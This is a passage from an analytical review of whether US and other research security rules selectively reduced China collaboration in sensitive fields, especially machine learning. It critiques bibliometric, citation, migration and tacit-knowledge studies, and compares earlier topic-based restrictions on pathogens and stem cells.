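Governments want research security rules to stop some collaborations and leave the rest alone. In the United States this approach is called "small yard, high fence", which means guarding a few technologies closely and keeping the others open. *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the phrase to Samm Sacks, a think-tank researcher, and notes that Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, endorsed the approach in April 2023. A rule that works this way has a selective effect, meaning it reduces collaboration more on the sensitive work it targets than on other work. If a rule reduces collaboration more in nursing than in computer science, it has not worked as intended, even if total collaboration falls.

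An analyst can check whether sensitive topics lost more collaboration than harmless ones by comparing American with European partners separately for each group of topics. The figures below are invented.

| Joint papers with China | Before the rule | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, sensitive topics | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| European, sensitive topics | 60 | 66 | +10% |
| American, harmless topics | 900 | 855 | −5% |
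| European, harmless topics | 540 | 594 | +10% |

If the American papers had grown like the European ones, there would have been 110 on sensitive topics and 990 on harmless ones. The rule therefore cut sensitive papers by 27 percent and harmless papers by 14 percent. Dividing each growth factor by its European equivalent gives the selective effect:

$$\frac{0.80/1.10}{0.95/1.10} \approx 0.84$$

Collaboration on sensitive topics fell 16 percent more than the general decline in collaboration with China would explain, so this rule did reduce collaboration more on sensitive topics than on harmless ones. It still prevented more harmless papers (135) than sensitive ones (30), because most research is harmless.

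Some rules are more likely than others to reduce collaboration disproportionately on sensitive topics. Canada's 2024 grant policy and Britain's certificate scheme are both based partly on what a researcher will work on. Most American measures are based on the person, institution or country, so they can have this effect only if sensitive work is concentrated among the people and places they cover, or if researchers in sensitive fields are more cautious.

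### China's international share, field by field

In the broadest comparison of fields, Wagner sorted Scopus subject categories into three tiers by their closeness to dual-use research, which has both civilian and military applications. The top tier contains computer science, engineering, materials science, chemical engineering, and physics and astronomy. After 2018, China's international share fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in these fields and by 8 to 24 points in psychology, nursing, dentistry and the health professions.

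This is the reverse of what a selective rule should produce. Wagner argues that the rules made every foreign partnership more difficult, so researchers kept only those worth the trouble. In her account, they kept their ties at the scientific frontier and dropped those that had continued out of habit or because someone had once trained abroad. If she is right, the rules mostly ended collaborations that did not concern security officials.

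The study can't support that conclusion. It measures China's collaboration with all foreign countries, while most of the rules Wagner has in mind are American. If a computer scientist in Wuhan replaces a coauthor in Illinois with one in Singapore, the international share does not change. The study also has no comparison group, and Wagner writes that the paper does not offer a causal estimate.

A bigger problem is that a field's international share depends on how fast its domestic output grew. Suppose an engineering field starts with 2,000 international papers and 8,000 domestic ones. If its international output stays flat and its domestic output grows by a fifth, its international share falls from 20 to 17 percent. Suppose a nursing field starts with 400 international papers and 600 domestic ones. If its international output grows by half and its domestic output triples, its share falls from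 40 to 25 percent. Nursing's share falls by 15 points and engineering's by only three, even though nursing gained 200 international papers and engineering gained none.

Growth in China's domestic research probably contributed to the falling share of international collaboration in health fields. Wagner attributes the fall mainly to growing Chinese capacity, and mentions that Chinese policy encouraged more domestic research in the fields that fell most. If domestic growth explains the drop in nursing, researchers there need not have abandoned their marginal foreign ties, and the contrast with engineering is weak evidence about security rules.

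Measuring declines in percentage points also makes losses look smaller in fields that had few internationally coauthored papers to begin with. A field in which half the papers have foreign coauthors can fall by 24 points, but one that starts at 20 percent can fall by at most 20. Proportional changes would be a fairer comparison.

The tiers also match the pattern less neatly than the summary suggests. The paper's appendix places psychology and neuroscience in the middle tier, though Wagner counts both among the fields that contracted most. The bottom tier includes medicine, social sciences, and arts and humanities, none of which she names among the steepest decliners. The contrast seems to be more between a few health and behavioural fields and the physical sciences than between harmless and sensitive work.

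The periods covered also differ. Wagner gives some results for 2018 to 2025 and others for 2018 to 2022. In the shorter period, the declines range from 2.7 points in engineering to 17.3 in psychology. When she compares the fields with the dual-use tiers, she also uses 2008 to 2022, a period in which the share rose in all five top-tier fields. Because that period starts ten years before the China Initiative, it mostly measures the earlier boom. The number of categories varies between 20 and 27, and seven fields, including materials science, physics and the health professions, had suspicious values for 2017.

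The paper's headline figure of 54 percent for growth in China's output since 2018 is wrong, because its own data show that output more than doubled. The error probably came from dividing the increase by the 2025 total instead of the 2018 total, which gives 54 percent. It doesn't affect the comparison between fields, but it understates the domestic growth that may be driving the result.

The categories are much too broad for studying machine learning. Computer science includes face recognition, but also database theory and research on how to teach programming. Suppose a quarter of China's computer science papers are international and a tenth of those are on sensitive topics. If a rule ended half of the sensitive collaborations, the field's international share would fall by about one percentage point. The fall of 3 to 6 points that Wagner reports for the top tier could easily include such a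 loss, and computer science would still seem resilient compared with dentistry.

Her account of which ties survive also conflicts with better evidence. Aghion and colleagues found the largest losses of joint papers among the most-cited Chinese researchers. If scientists were protecting their most valuable partnerships, those researchers should have had the smallest losses. In the same study, long-standing partnerships held up better than new ones, which partly supports her account, but a long-standing partnership isn't necessarily an especially good one.

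Chinese computer scientists did not lose their foreign partners in large numbers. The international share in sensitive fields fell only slightly, which is evidence against the claim that security rules closed off those fields as a whole.

### Did researchers change their work or their words?

In the second part of her study, Wagner tested whether researchers worried about scrutiny responded instead by keeping the project and the partner but describing the work in more innocent language. She compared the titles and abstracts of about 4,000 computer science papers from 2014 to 2017 that had a Chinese address with those of 5,000 from 2019 to 2023. As a baseline, she used 6,400 and 8,000 papers from the whole world. The table shows how often some of the terms appeared per thousand words in the later period relative to the earlier one.

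| Term | Papers with a Chinese address | All papers |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | −100% | −53% |
| Face recognition | −31% | −32% |
| Malware | −83% | −11% |
| Authentication | −72% | −14% |
| Cryptography | −63% | −6% |
| Jamming | −51% | +382% |
| Surveillance | −45% | +17% |
| Adversarial | +435% | +114% |
| Drone | +629% | +147% |
| Agriculture | +1,580% | +289% |

On average, dual-use terms became more common, by 122 percent in the Chinese papers and 86 percent worldwide, but a few very large increases dominate these averages. Among the 19 dual-use terms Wagner lists, the median change was a fall of 31 percent in the Chinese papers and a rise of 48 percent worldwide. Civilian terms such as "education" and "sustainability" rose faster in the Chinese papers. Wagner interprets this pattern as researchers moving their language away from topics that attract suspicion, but she leaves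 open whether the research itself changed.

The first two rows of the table show why a drop in a single phrase should be interpreted with caution. "Facial recognition" and "face recognition" mean the same thing, yet one disappeared from the Chinese papers while the other followed the world trend almost exactly. An author trying to hide work on the topic would be unlikely to drop one phrase and keep the other.

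Small numbers are a more likely cause. Wagner reports percentages without the counts behind them, and only 65 to 70 percent of the papers had abstracts. Suppose "facial recognition" occurred four times in the earlier Chinese sample. If its frequency had fallen in line with the world trend, it would have occurred about 2.4 times in the later sample, which is a quarter larger. Chance alone would then produce no occurrences roughly one time in ten. With dozens of terms on the list, a few would fall sharply even if nobody had changed anything. "Jamming" is also rare in civilian computer science, as Wagner notes, so its divergence of 433 points may be due to a handful of papers. She calls the results preliminary and plans to repeat the analysis on the full population.

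Chance is a less convincing explanation for "authentication" and "cryptography", which are common words in computer science. Authors may have relabelled their work or done less of it.

The terms that became more common are evidence against relabelling. "Drone" is among the most military-sounding words in the field, yet it became seven times as common in the Chinese papers. An author worried enough to remove "authentication", which covers everyday tasks such as logging in to a bank account, would surely have replaced "drone" too. "Adversarial" sounds hostile but usually refers to ordinary deep learning methods, such as generative adversarial networks, which train two models against each other to produce realistic images.

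Some of the other shifts look like ordinary changes in research fashion. Wagner reports that "fuzzy", "nonlinear", "fault" and "simulation" declined in the Chinese papers but not worldwide, and suggests that these words have dual-use associations. The words are also common in control engineering and fuzzy logic, older approaches that became less popular as deep learning became dominant. If Chinese computer science had more of that work to begin with, that could explain why the decline appeared only in the Chinese papers.

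There is better evidence that the research topics themselves changed. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, China's AI research shifted towards methods that need less computing power, such as compressing models, fine-tuning only a small part of them, and running them on phones and other small devices (edge AI). Wagner found the word "edge" rising in Chinese papers but not in the baseline, and counts it as politically neutral language, but it may have risen simply because more papers were about edge AI. Jin and colleagues do not prove that the chip controls caused the shift, since ways to run large models with less computing power became attractive to everyone at about the same time. But they measured China's emphasis on these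 topics relative to the rest of its research, and a shortage of chips is a good reason to work on them.

A more basic problem with the word analysis is that it doesn't isolate collaborations. It covers any paper with a Chinese address, and most of those have no foreign coauthor, so their authors have little to fear from NIH or the FBI. If American scrutiny led authors to choose safer words, the change should be largest in papers written with Americans, but Wagner did not separate those out.

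Machine learning papers name the datasets they use, which offers a good way to detect relabelling. An author can replace "facial recognition" with "visual representation learning" in the abstract, but the paper will still report accuracy on standard face datasets. An analyst could select papers by dataset and check whether their abstracts became vaguer after 2018. If the number of papers using face datasets held steady while the word "face" disappeared from their abstracts, that would be relabelling, whereas if the number of papers fell too, researchers had moved to other topics.

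### Narrower topics

The findings are different for US-China papers specifically. The Quincy Institute paper, which Wagner co-wrote, reports that over a decade joint papers on "advanced neural network applications" fell by 54 percent, and those on advanced wireless technology fell by almost as much. Joint papers on liver disease rose by 56 percent and those on genetic associations by 78 percent. The paper concludes that the two countries are decoupling in strategically sensitive areas, which is nearly the opposite of what Wagner wrote about fields six months later.

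Both can be true if Chinese researchers wrote far fewer neural network papers with Americans but made up the difference with partners elsewhere, so that their international share barely moved. In that case, American rules did have a selective effect on American partnerships, but it doesn't show up in the totals.

The topic figures are weak evidence for this, though. The paper lists only the five topics that fell sharply and the five that rose sharply, and omits those in between. Three of the five that fell are topic modelling (a way of sorting documents by theme), a method of cleaning water, and urban transport, none of which is obviously sensitive. Some of the percentages may also be based on very few papers. The two largest increases, 77.78 and 55.56 percent, are exactly seven ninths and five ninths, as would happen if a topic went from nine papers to 16 or from 18 to 28. The paper also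 suggests that part of the decline reflects Chinese industrial policy steering Chinese researchers, rather than American rules.

OECD's *Growing securitisation in technology risks co-operation on responses to global crises* reports that most of the fall in US-China papers since 2020 was in engineering and the natural sciences. Those fields also account for most of the joint papers, so their share of the fall does not show that they were affected selectively. If a rule reduced collaboration at the same rate in every field, a field with 80 percent of the papers would account for about 80 percent of the losses. ASPI similarly found a decline in critical technologies but did not compare them with anything else.

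Within AI, computer vision is the best subfield in which to look for a loss of collaboration on sensitive topics, because it includes face recognition and the tracking of people across cameras. Li and colleagues' study of AI conferences found that the international share of papers at the main vision conferences kept growing, to 40 percent in 2020–2024, the highest of the five subfields. The US-China pair was the largest source of collaboration in most of the subfields, including vision. These figures give no sign that researchers pulled back from international collaboration in the subfield closest to surveillance.

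Sensitivity doesn't easily explain the sharp fall that the study found in machine learning, since much of that subfield is more abstract than vision. The fall is also less reliable than the vision result, because the study found papers through DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign. ICML and ICLR generally don't use DOIs, while the vision conferences publish through IEEE and Springer, which do. The vision result is still only suggestive, because vision also covers tumour detection and photo editing, and growth in other areas could hide a loss in surveillance research.

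*Emerging and established topics in drone research* (Hladchenko, 2026) covers a still narrower field, using 65,036 journal articles from 2020 to 2025. China's share of the authorship grew to 22 percent, while the American and western European shares shrank. A growing share of the citations to Chinese articles came from other Chinese articles, but the number from the United States and Europe also increased. These findings fit the rise of "drone" in Wagner's abstracts and suggest that the rise reflects a real boom. Hladchenko did not count joint papers, so the study is not evidence about collaboration. The data also begin after most of the American measures, and by 2025 the database had no identified affiliation for 43 percent of the authorship.

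Patents allow the finest division by topic. Yang and colleagues divided technology into 39,076 fields and found that American applications to the Chinese patent office fell by only about 5 percent overall after the trade conflict began in January 2018, with the losses concentrated in 11.8 percent of the fields, where applications dropped steeply. They conclude that American policy did fit the description "small yard, high fence", meaning strict restrictions on a narrow set of technologies.

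But no official list defined that yard. An algorithm sorted the fields into three groups according to how applications changed, and the study labelled the group with the steepest fall as the one that policy had hit. Sorting noisy data this way will always produce some large losses, as well as some gains. For Chinese applications to the American patent office, the estimated effect on a logarithmic scale was −0.45 in the losing group, +0.43 in the winning group and close to zero overall. The losing fields included biomass energy and equipment for making electric vehicles, which are odd targets for security restrictions. China had also nearly caught up in these fields, whereas Sacks had proposed guarding technologies that China knew relatively little about.

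A different team, also Li and colleagues, found that American scientists in high-risk fields lost more funding. This finding has the same weakness, because the team defined high-risk fields by how many people had stopped publishing.

An experiment avoids most of these problems. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked scientists and policymakers in the United States to judge research proposals that were identical except for whether a key collaborator was based in China or Germany. Both groups were less willing to support the version with the collaborator in China. Among 1,249 policymakers and foreign policy experts, 28 percent supported that version unconditionally, compared with 68 percent for the German one. *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI,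 reports that support was lower for the Chinese version in all four fields tested (batteries, biotechnology, robotics and environmental science).

If the scientists who review proposals dislike a Chinese partner in environmental science about as much as in robotics, they are reacting to the country and hardly at all to the topic. Supporting an imaginary proposal is very different from writing a paper, and three of the four fields are on American lists of critical technologies, so the comparison depends heavily on the fourth, environmental science. Still, this is the only evidence here where nothing but the partner's country differed.

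### A study that could settle it

The missing study would make the comparison described at the start of this section, using papers from the main machine learning and computer vision conferences. An analyst would download the papers from the conference websites for every year from about 2012, keep those that researchers in China wrote with coauthors in the United States or Europe, and sort them by topic.

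Topics have to be sorted into sensitive and harmless before anyone looks at which ones lost papers. *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (Wagner and Simon, 2026) proposes a scheme that could be adapted for this. It rates a field on the kind of harm it could do, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A field is green if all three are low, yellow if at least one is elevated, and red if two or more are high or if the consequences alone would be catastrophic.

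Official lists cannot replace a rating of how sensitive each topic is. The White House list of February 2024 has 18 entries, one of which is "artificial intelligence", so it treats all of machine learning as sensitive and leaves no harmless topics for comparison. The lists also change. In November 2025 the Pentagon cut its critical technology areas from 14 to six, and a study that used the new list to judge events in 2019 would be applying a standard that did not exist at the time. It would be better to have several machine learning researchers rate topics from descriptions written before 2018, without seeing the authors' names or countries. They would presumably give high scores to recognising people across cameras, detecting objects from drones and coordinating swarms, and low scores to recommending films and segmenting tumours.

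The analyst should group papers by their datasets and methods as well as their abstracts, so that reworded abstracts aren't mistaken for a change of topic. The analyst should also exclude papers that count as collaborations only because one author has two affiliations.

The sample would be small. Suppose the conferences together yield 100 sensitive US-China papers and 67 sensitive Europe-China papers a year, and ten times as many papers overall. With three years of data before a rule and three years after it, the study would have a good chance of detecting a selective effect only if sensitive topics lost about a third more collaboration than harmless ones. It would miss a difference of a tenth. Adding robotics and speech conferences would help, as would adding more years, but more rules were also introduced after 2018.

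Europe may soon allow a cleaner test. According to Hladchenko, the European Commission announced in late 2025 that it would exclude Chinese universities from roughly half of the calls in Horizon Europe. The other half stay open, under the same funder and in the same years. If joint papers with China decline only in the topics of the closed calls, the rule will have been selective. If they also decline in the topics of the open calls, European researchers will have become generally cautious, like the Americans in the experiment.

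## Knowledge that moves without coauthorship

Coauthorship data record who worked together, but governments that restrict research ties mostly care about who learns what. Suppose the invented professor drops her former student in Shanghai and publishes the cheaper training method with a colleague in Ohio. He can read the paper on the day she posts it, run her code, adapt any model she releases, and perhaps hire one of her doctoral students a year later. The data show one fewer US-China paper, but he may still learn, some months later, most of what he would have learned as a coauthor. A joint paper can also transfer very little, if each side contributes a part and never explains it to the other.

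### Reading and citation

Reference lists are a rough record of what researchers read. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) used them in *Building a Wall Around Science* to test whether Chinese scientists drew less on American work after relations between the two countries began to worsen, which they date to 2016. Their May 2025 revision covers 2.1 million papers in science, engineering and medicine published between 2011 and 2019 by teams working entirely in China.

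For each paper, they calculated the shares of references that went to American and British papers, then compared how the two shares changed from 2016. A fall in both could mean that Chinese authors had more good Chinese work to cite, so the estimate is the fall in the American share beyond any fall in the British one. They chose Britain because it funds research at a similar level to the United States, works on a similar mix of fields and is the other main destination for Chinese researchers who study abroad.

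Flynn and colleagues report the percentages in the first two rows of the results table, and the other two are approximations based on their coefficients.

| References to American papers | Average share | Change relative to British papers | Change as % of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21% | −1.4 points | −6.5% |
| Up to five years old | 14% | −1.4 points | −10% |
| Most-cited 1% of their field | 33% | −1.4 points | −4% |
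| Most-cited 1%, up to five years old | 28% | −3.2 points | −12% |

Flynn and colleagues argue that the losses were largest for recent and highly cited work. They think this suggests Chinese scientists were losing touch with American research, because scientists who had only changed their citing habits would have cut all references equally. The table supports the claim about recent papers, but highly cited papers of all ages lost proportionally less than the average American paper.

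The comparison with Britain has a weakness. It removes the growth of Chinese science only if that growth would have lowered both shares by the same number of percentage points. Before 2016, the American share was 18.2 points higher than the British one. If Chinese authors had cut their citations to both countries by 7.6 percent because they had more Chinese papers to choose from, the gap would have narrowed by

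$$18.2 \times 0.076 \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

which is the whole estimated effect. The best reply is that the gap held steady before 2016, although Chinese science was already growing quickly.

The early start of the decline is harder to explain. Researchers had finished many of the 2016 papers before Donald Trump won the election that November, and the China Initiative and the NIH letters came two years later. A political cause fits the later years of the decline better than its beginning, and research security rules can't have started it.

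Flynn and colleagues found no matching fall in American citations to Chinese work. Across 2.8 million papers, these citations changed by almost the same amount for American teams as for British teams. But the estimate is imprecise because Chinese papers made up less than 2 percent of the references. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 9 percent to a rise of about 7 percent, so Americans could have cut their citations by as much as the Chinese did. American teams with an ethnically Chinese coauthor did cite Chinese work less.

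The study gives no separate estimate for machine learning. Citations are also a poorer record of what researchers learn in that field than in most, because a researcher can pick up a method from a code repository or a blog post without ever citing a paper.

### Open models and code

Machine learning researchers can pass on a working system as well as a description of it. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (Zhou, Brunke and Tao, 2023) reports that the share of papers with public code at least doubled between 2016 and 2021 at the main conferences in machine learning, robotics and control. Companies also publish the weights of some large language models, so anyone can download, run and further train these models.

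Meta's Llama models were a key part of 106 NeurIPS 2025 papers by authors at Chinese institutions, according to WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*. The Deep View reports from the same analysis that more than 60 papers by American authors used Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Together, that makes at least 166 uses of the other country's models, compared with 141 papers that had authors in both countries. These groups overlap, since a joint paper that used Llama counts in two.

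The true numbers are probably higher. WIRED found the transformer, a network design from Google, in only 292 papers by Chinese authors. Nearly every current language model, including Llama and Qwen, is a transformer, so the analysis must have missed many papers that used one without emphasizing it.

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many Chinese laboratories built their first language models on Llama and its architecture. Within a little over two years, they no longer depended on American-trained models. None of this required an American coauthor. The same laboratories might have reached that point without Llama, only later.

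American restrictions may have made open models more attractive in China. Jin and colleagues studied software repositories for language models around major American policy announcements and counted forks, the copies developers make to modify a project. Weekly forks per repository rose by 0.143 for repositories associated with China, or about one extra fork every seven weeks, and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States.

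The gap was widest around export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips, which fits with developers wanting models they could run and adapt themselves. But a popular Chinese release in the same weeks would produce a similar rise, and there were many such releases. In 2024 Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 family alone.

Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, and that companies only modestly favor domestic models in their papers. American patents, however, often name Llama and ChatGPT but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and compliance staff discourage companies from mentioning Chinese models. The delay in publishing patent applications could also contribute, since the Chinese models became popular later.

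A downloaded model lets a laboratory use a capability without learning how to produce it. A user can't tell from the weights how the developer cleaned the training data or which experiments failed. People carry this knowledge with them when they change jobs.

### Students and researchers who move

American universities were already losing Chinese doctoral students before the visa ban of 2020. Flynn and colleagues studied 129,223 people who began doctorates between 2008 and 2019, using CVs from ORCID, a website where academics post their education and employment. They compared students with Chinese names to other students, controlling for field, starting year and the country of their earlier degree.

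From 2016, the probability that a student with a Chinese name enrolled in the United States fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to other students, or 15 percent of the overall average. Among those from top universities it fell by 5.7 points. The students' probability of enrolling in another English-speaking country rose by 2.2 points, so a good part of the decline came from students going to places such as Britain instead. They didn't stay in China in greater numbers. This matters for any attempt to limit what students learn, because a student who goes to Toronto instead of Illinois may learn much the same things.

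Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities also became less likely to take their first job in the United States, by 3.6 percentage points. The average probability across all graduates was about 85 percent.

Flynn and colleagues attribute these changes mainly to a hostile climate rather than to any particular rule. Enrolment fell in Republican-leaning states but not in Democratic ones. At one university in a Republican-leaning state, applications from Chinese nationals fell by about a third relative to other applications, while a university in a Democratic state had no such fall. Two universities are a small sample. The state comparison is stronger evidence, though it could also reflect differences in universities' reputations or fees.

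CSET estimated, with low confidence, that the 2020 visa ban could block 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) each year, or 16 to 27 percent. CSET assumed that the ban covered eleven Chinese universities on the Entity List and practically every STEM field.

Actual refusals were lower, at least at first. Consular officers refused 1,964 visa applications under the ban in fiscal 2021, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The State Department had also revoked more than 1,000 existing visas by the autumn of 2020. The PIE News, which covers international education, reports that 47 applicants overcame their refusals. VOA says the refusals equaled about 2 percent of the visas issued to Chinese students that year, but those visas include ones for undergraduates,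 whom the ban exempts. If all 1,964 applicants had been starting STEM graduate degrees, they would have made up about 10 percent of a normal year's intake.

Refusals may have fallen short of CSET's estimate because officials used a narrower list of universities, or because the pandemic had disrupted travel. Some students from Harbin or Beihang will also have seen no point in applying, and a count of refusals leaves them out.

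A much larger measure may follow. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in "critical fields", a term he did not define (Fortune, 2025). Guerra (2025), in *How will revoking Chinese student visas actually work?*, estimated that a narrow reading would affect between several hundred and 2,000 graduate students. A broad reading could affect over 150,000 people, more than half of all students from mainland China and Hong Kong in the United States.

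The best data on leading AI researchers come from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced 100 authors from a random sample of NeurIPS 2019 papers. All 100 had earned their first degrees in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

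That is close to the long-run rate of about 90 percent for Chinese researchers who take American doctorates, so there is no sign of an exodus. But a sample of 100 can't rule out a small effect, because its standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, almost as large as the drop Flynn and colleagues found in the share of new graduates who stay.

A headcount may also understate how much knowledge left with the ten. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Five became professors at leading Chinese universities, where they can train many others.

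Sheehan and Zhuang are more worried about new arrivals. In 2019, 56 percent of NeurIPS authors with first degrees from China were at American institutions. By 2022, nearly half of all NeurIPS authors had Chinese first degrees, and 28 percent of all authors were at Chinese institutions. If almost everyone at the Chinese institutions had studied in China, as in 2019, at most about 44 percent of the Chinese-educated authors could have been in the United States. Their number in the United States may still not have fallen, because many more authors had Chinese first degrees. Chinese-educated authors at American institutions made up about 16 percent of all NeurIPS authors in 2019 and could have made up as much as 22 percent in 2022.

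Some researchers who stayed in the United States published less. Flynn and colleagues matched 45,177 ethnically Chinese researchers in the country with 228,139 others. From 2016 to 2019, the Chinese group published about 8 percent fewer papers than expected, and 11 percent fewer in journals with American publishers. They were also 10 percent more likely to stop publishing, equivalent to about 1,860 extra departures by the study's estimate.

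Output fell about as much among researchers who had no Chinese coauthors, grants, addresses or citations, so the loss of coauthors in China can't be the whole explanation. Flynn and colleagues suggest fear as another explanation, and add that professors who relied on Chinese doctoral students had fewer to recruit.

Researchers in China lost much less. Those who had mostly cited American work published 2.4 percent fewer papers than those who had mostly cited British work, a difference that could be due to chance. This estimate is close to the 2 percent loss that Aghion and colleagues found among Chinese researchers who relied on American coauthors. If worse access to American research slowed Chinese scientists, the effect was small up to 2019.

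### What papers leave out

Tacit knowledge is the best explanation for why losing a coauthor could matter even when papers, code and models are public. It is the know-how that people find hard to write down and usually pick up by working together. The sociologist Harry Collins gave the classic example in the 1970s, when he studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one, and none succeeded from written instructions alone.

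Machine learning has know-how of this kind. When the error of a large model suddenly jumps during training, an experienced researcher may know whether to wait, restart from an earlier point or look for a bug. She will report the final settings in her paper and probably not mention the jump, but a former student who spends two months on video calls with her will hear about it.

The closest thing to a measurement is an experiment with AI agents. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built a system that reads a machine learning paper and tries to write working code for it. They adapted three categories of tacit knowledge from Collins:

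- *Relational* knowledge is what authors omit because they assume readers know earlier work. The system looks for it in the code of papers that the target paper cites.
- *Somatic* knowledge comes from practice. The system approximates it by running its code, reading the errors and results, and trying again.
- *Collective* knowledge consists of a community's shared habits, such as standard ways of preparing data. The system infers it by reproducing groups of related papers.

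On 40 recent papers, the system's code came within about 10 percent of the original code's performance on average, and the system did not consult the authors. Tacit knowledge therefore seems to be a lower barrier here than it was for Collins's lasers, mostly because a machine learning researcher can test a guess by running a program. Coding agents have also improved since the study appeared in March 2026, which should lower the barrier further.

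The experiment does not show that personal contact has become unnecessary. A gap of 10 percent can be larger than the improvement that made a paper worth publishing. The system also relied on related papers with public code, which a really new method may not have.

The study's definition of tacit knowledge also excludes the kind that matters most to this argument. Let $\Phi$ be all the decisions needed to reproduce a paper, $R_0$ the paper alone, and $R_3$ the paper plus related papers, their code and the results of test runs. The tacit knowledge is then

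$$K = \{\varphi \in \Phi : \varphi \text{ does not follow from } R_0 \text{ but does follow from } R_3\}$$

$K$ excludes anything a researcher could learn only from the authors, because public material and trial runs would never reveal it. The 40 test papers also had to be cheap enough for an agent to run repeatedly. A laboratory can't use trial and error so freely when a single training run costs millions of dollars, so advice from someone who has done it before should be worth most in those cases.

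Evidence from other sciences suggests that being in the same place helps ideas spread. *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (2021) reports a survey that asked scientists how much particular references had influenced their papers. Influence was strongest when the scientists worked very near the researchers they cited. But people may choose to work near those whose ideas they already share, so proximity may not be the cause.

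*Proximity Matters* (2024), a study of AI collaborations, reviews the argument that tacit knowledge requires frequent meetings in person. It also cites the well-known objection that being nearby is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to work together and learn from each other. Neither point measures how much know-how machine learning researchers pass on face to face.

*Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) found that professors who changed universities gained more new collaborators, but their output and the novelty of their work hardly changed. This is some evidence against the idea that daily contact with new colleagues transfers a lot of know-how, since the professors' work might then be expected to change more. But the study follows the professors who moved, and the benefit may go to the colleagues and students they joined.

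No published study appears to have measured how much know-how machine learning researchers gain from foreign coauthors beyond what they could get from papers and code. If people pass on know-how mainly by working side by side, writing a joint paper over video calls between Michigan and Shanghai may transfer less of it than five years as a doctoral student in Michigan. Conferences offer some of the same contact, and The Wire China puts normal attendance at NeurIPS in the tens of thousands. A student who can't get a US visa can't do a doctorate or attend conferences in the United States, even if he still coauthors papers with Americans.

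## What happened when rules targeted topics instead of foreign partners

Most research security rules restrict partners, so researchers can still study the same topic with someone else. Containment means keeping knowledge of how to build a dangerous capability within an approved group, so it has to restrict the research itself. The United States has restricted a few topics before. After it tightened its rules on dangerous pathogens, laboratories published more papers, but each paper cost more. A limit on federal funding for stem cell research set American scientists back for about three years, and then they largely caught up. Export controls on encryption weakened commercial products but did not keep the methods secret.

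### Dangerous pathogens

In 1995 a man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria from a culture collection by pretending to run a laboratory. No law prohibited him from having them (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). Congress then made laboratories register before they shipped or received certain organisms, known as select agents. After someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held anthrax. The list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that only kept samples had not had to register. Under laws passed in 2001 and 2002, the government now registers and inspects every laboratory that holds a select agent and vets everyone with access.

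In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias and colleagues studied the rules' effects by comparing anthrax and Ebola research before and after 2002 with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover. The first two columns show their figures as Morse reports them, and the other two are derived from those figures.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million, before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper | Rise relative to *Klebsiella* |
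|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times | – |

Research on the unregulated bacterium became about 50 percent more expensive over the same period, so the rules may not account for all of the two- to fivefold cost increase usually attributed to them. Morse adds that the study did not account for the type of research, and that work with animals in high-security laboratories is expensive with or without registration. Funding for anthrax and Ebola research also grew after the 2001 attacks, and papers take time to follow funding. If an agency quadruples a field's budget and the papers take two years to appear, papers per dollar will at first fall by three quarters, even without new paperwork.

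The number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose markedly. American scientists did not leave the field in large numbers, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010), a summary from the team's university. New authors entered, though many did not stay.

Coauthorship between American and foreign scientists grew for Ebola and shrank for part of the anthrax research. Oddly, it shrank in the work that the rules affected least, which did not involve live, virulent bacteria. Either researchers became more cautious than the law required or something else caused the drop. Scientists whom Dias and colleagues interviewed said the rules had not ended their partnerships but had made sending samples slower and more tedious, particularly to foreign partners.

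Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010 and one confirmed loss in 3,412 transfers. Thefts were presumably rare before the rules too, so this is weak evidence that the rules prevented any. The rules also did not limit what scientists could publish. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* explains that policy proposals in the years before 2001 centred on physical controls and on who had access to pathogens, and that the new laws strengthened both. The government therefore gained control over the samples, while published knowledge about the organisms grew faster than before.

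### Embryonic stem cells

Human embryonic stem cells, which scientists obtain from embryos, can develop into any type of cell in the body. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal grants could pay for research on cell lines (self-renewing laboratory cultures) that already existed, but not for creating or studying new lines. The policy did not restrict private, state or local money.

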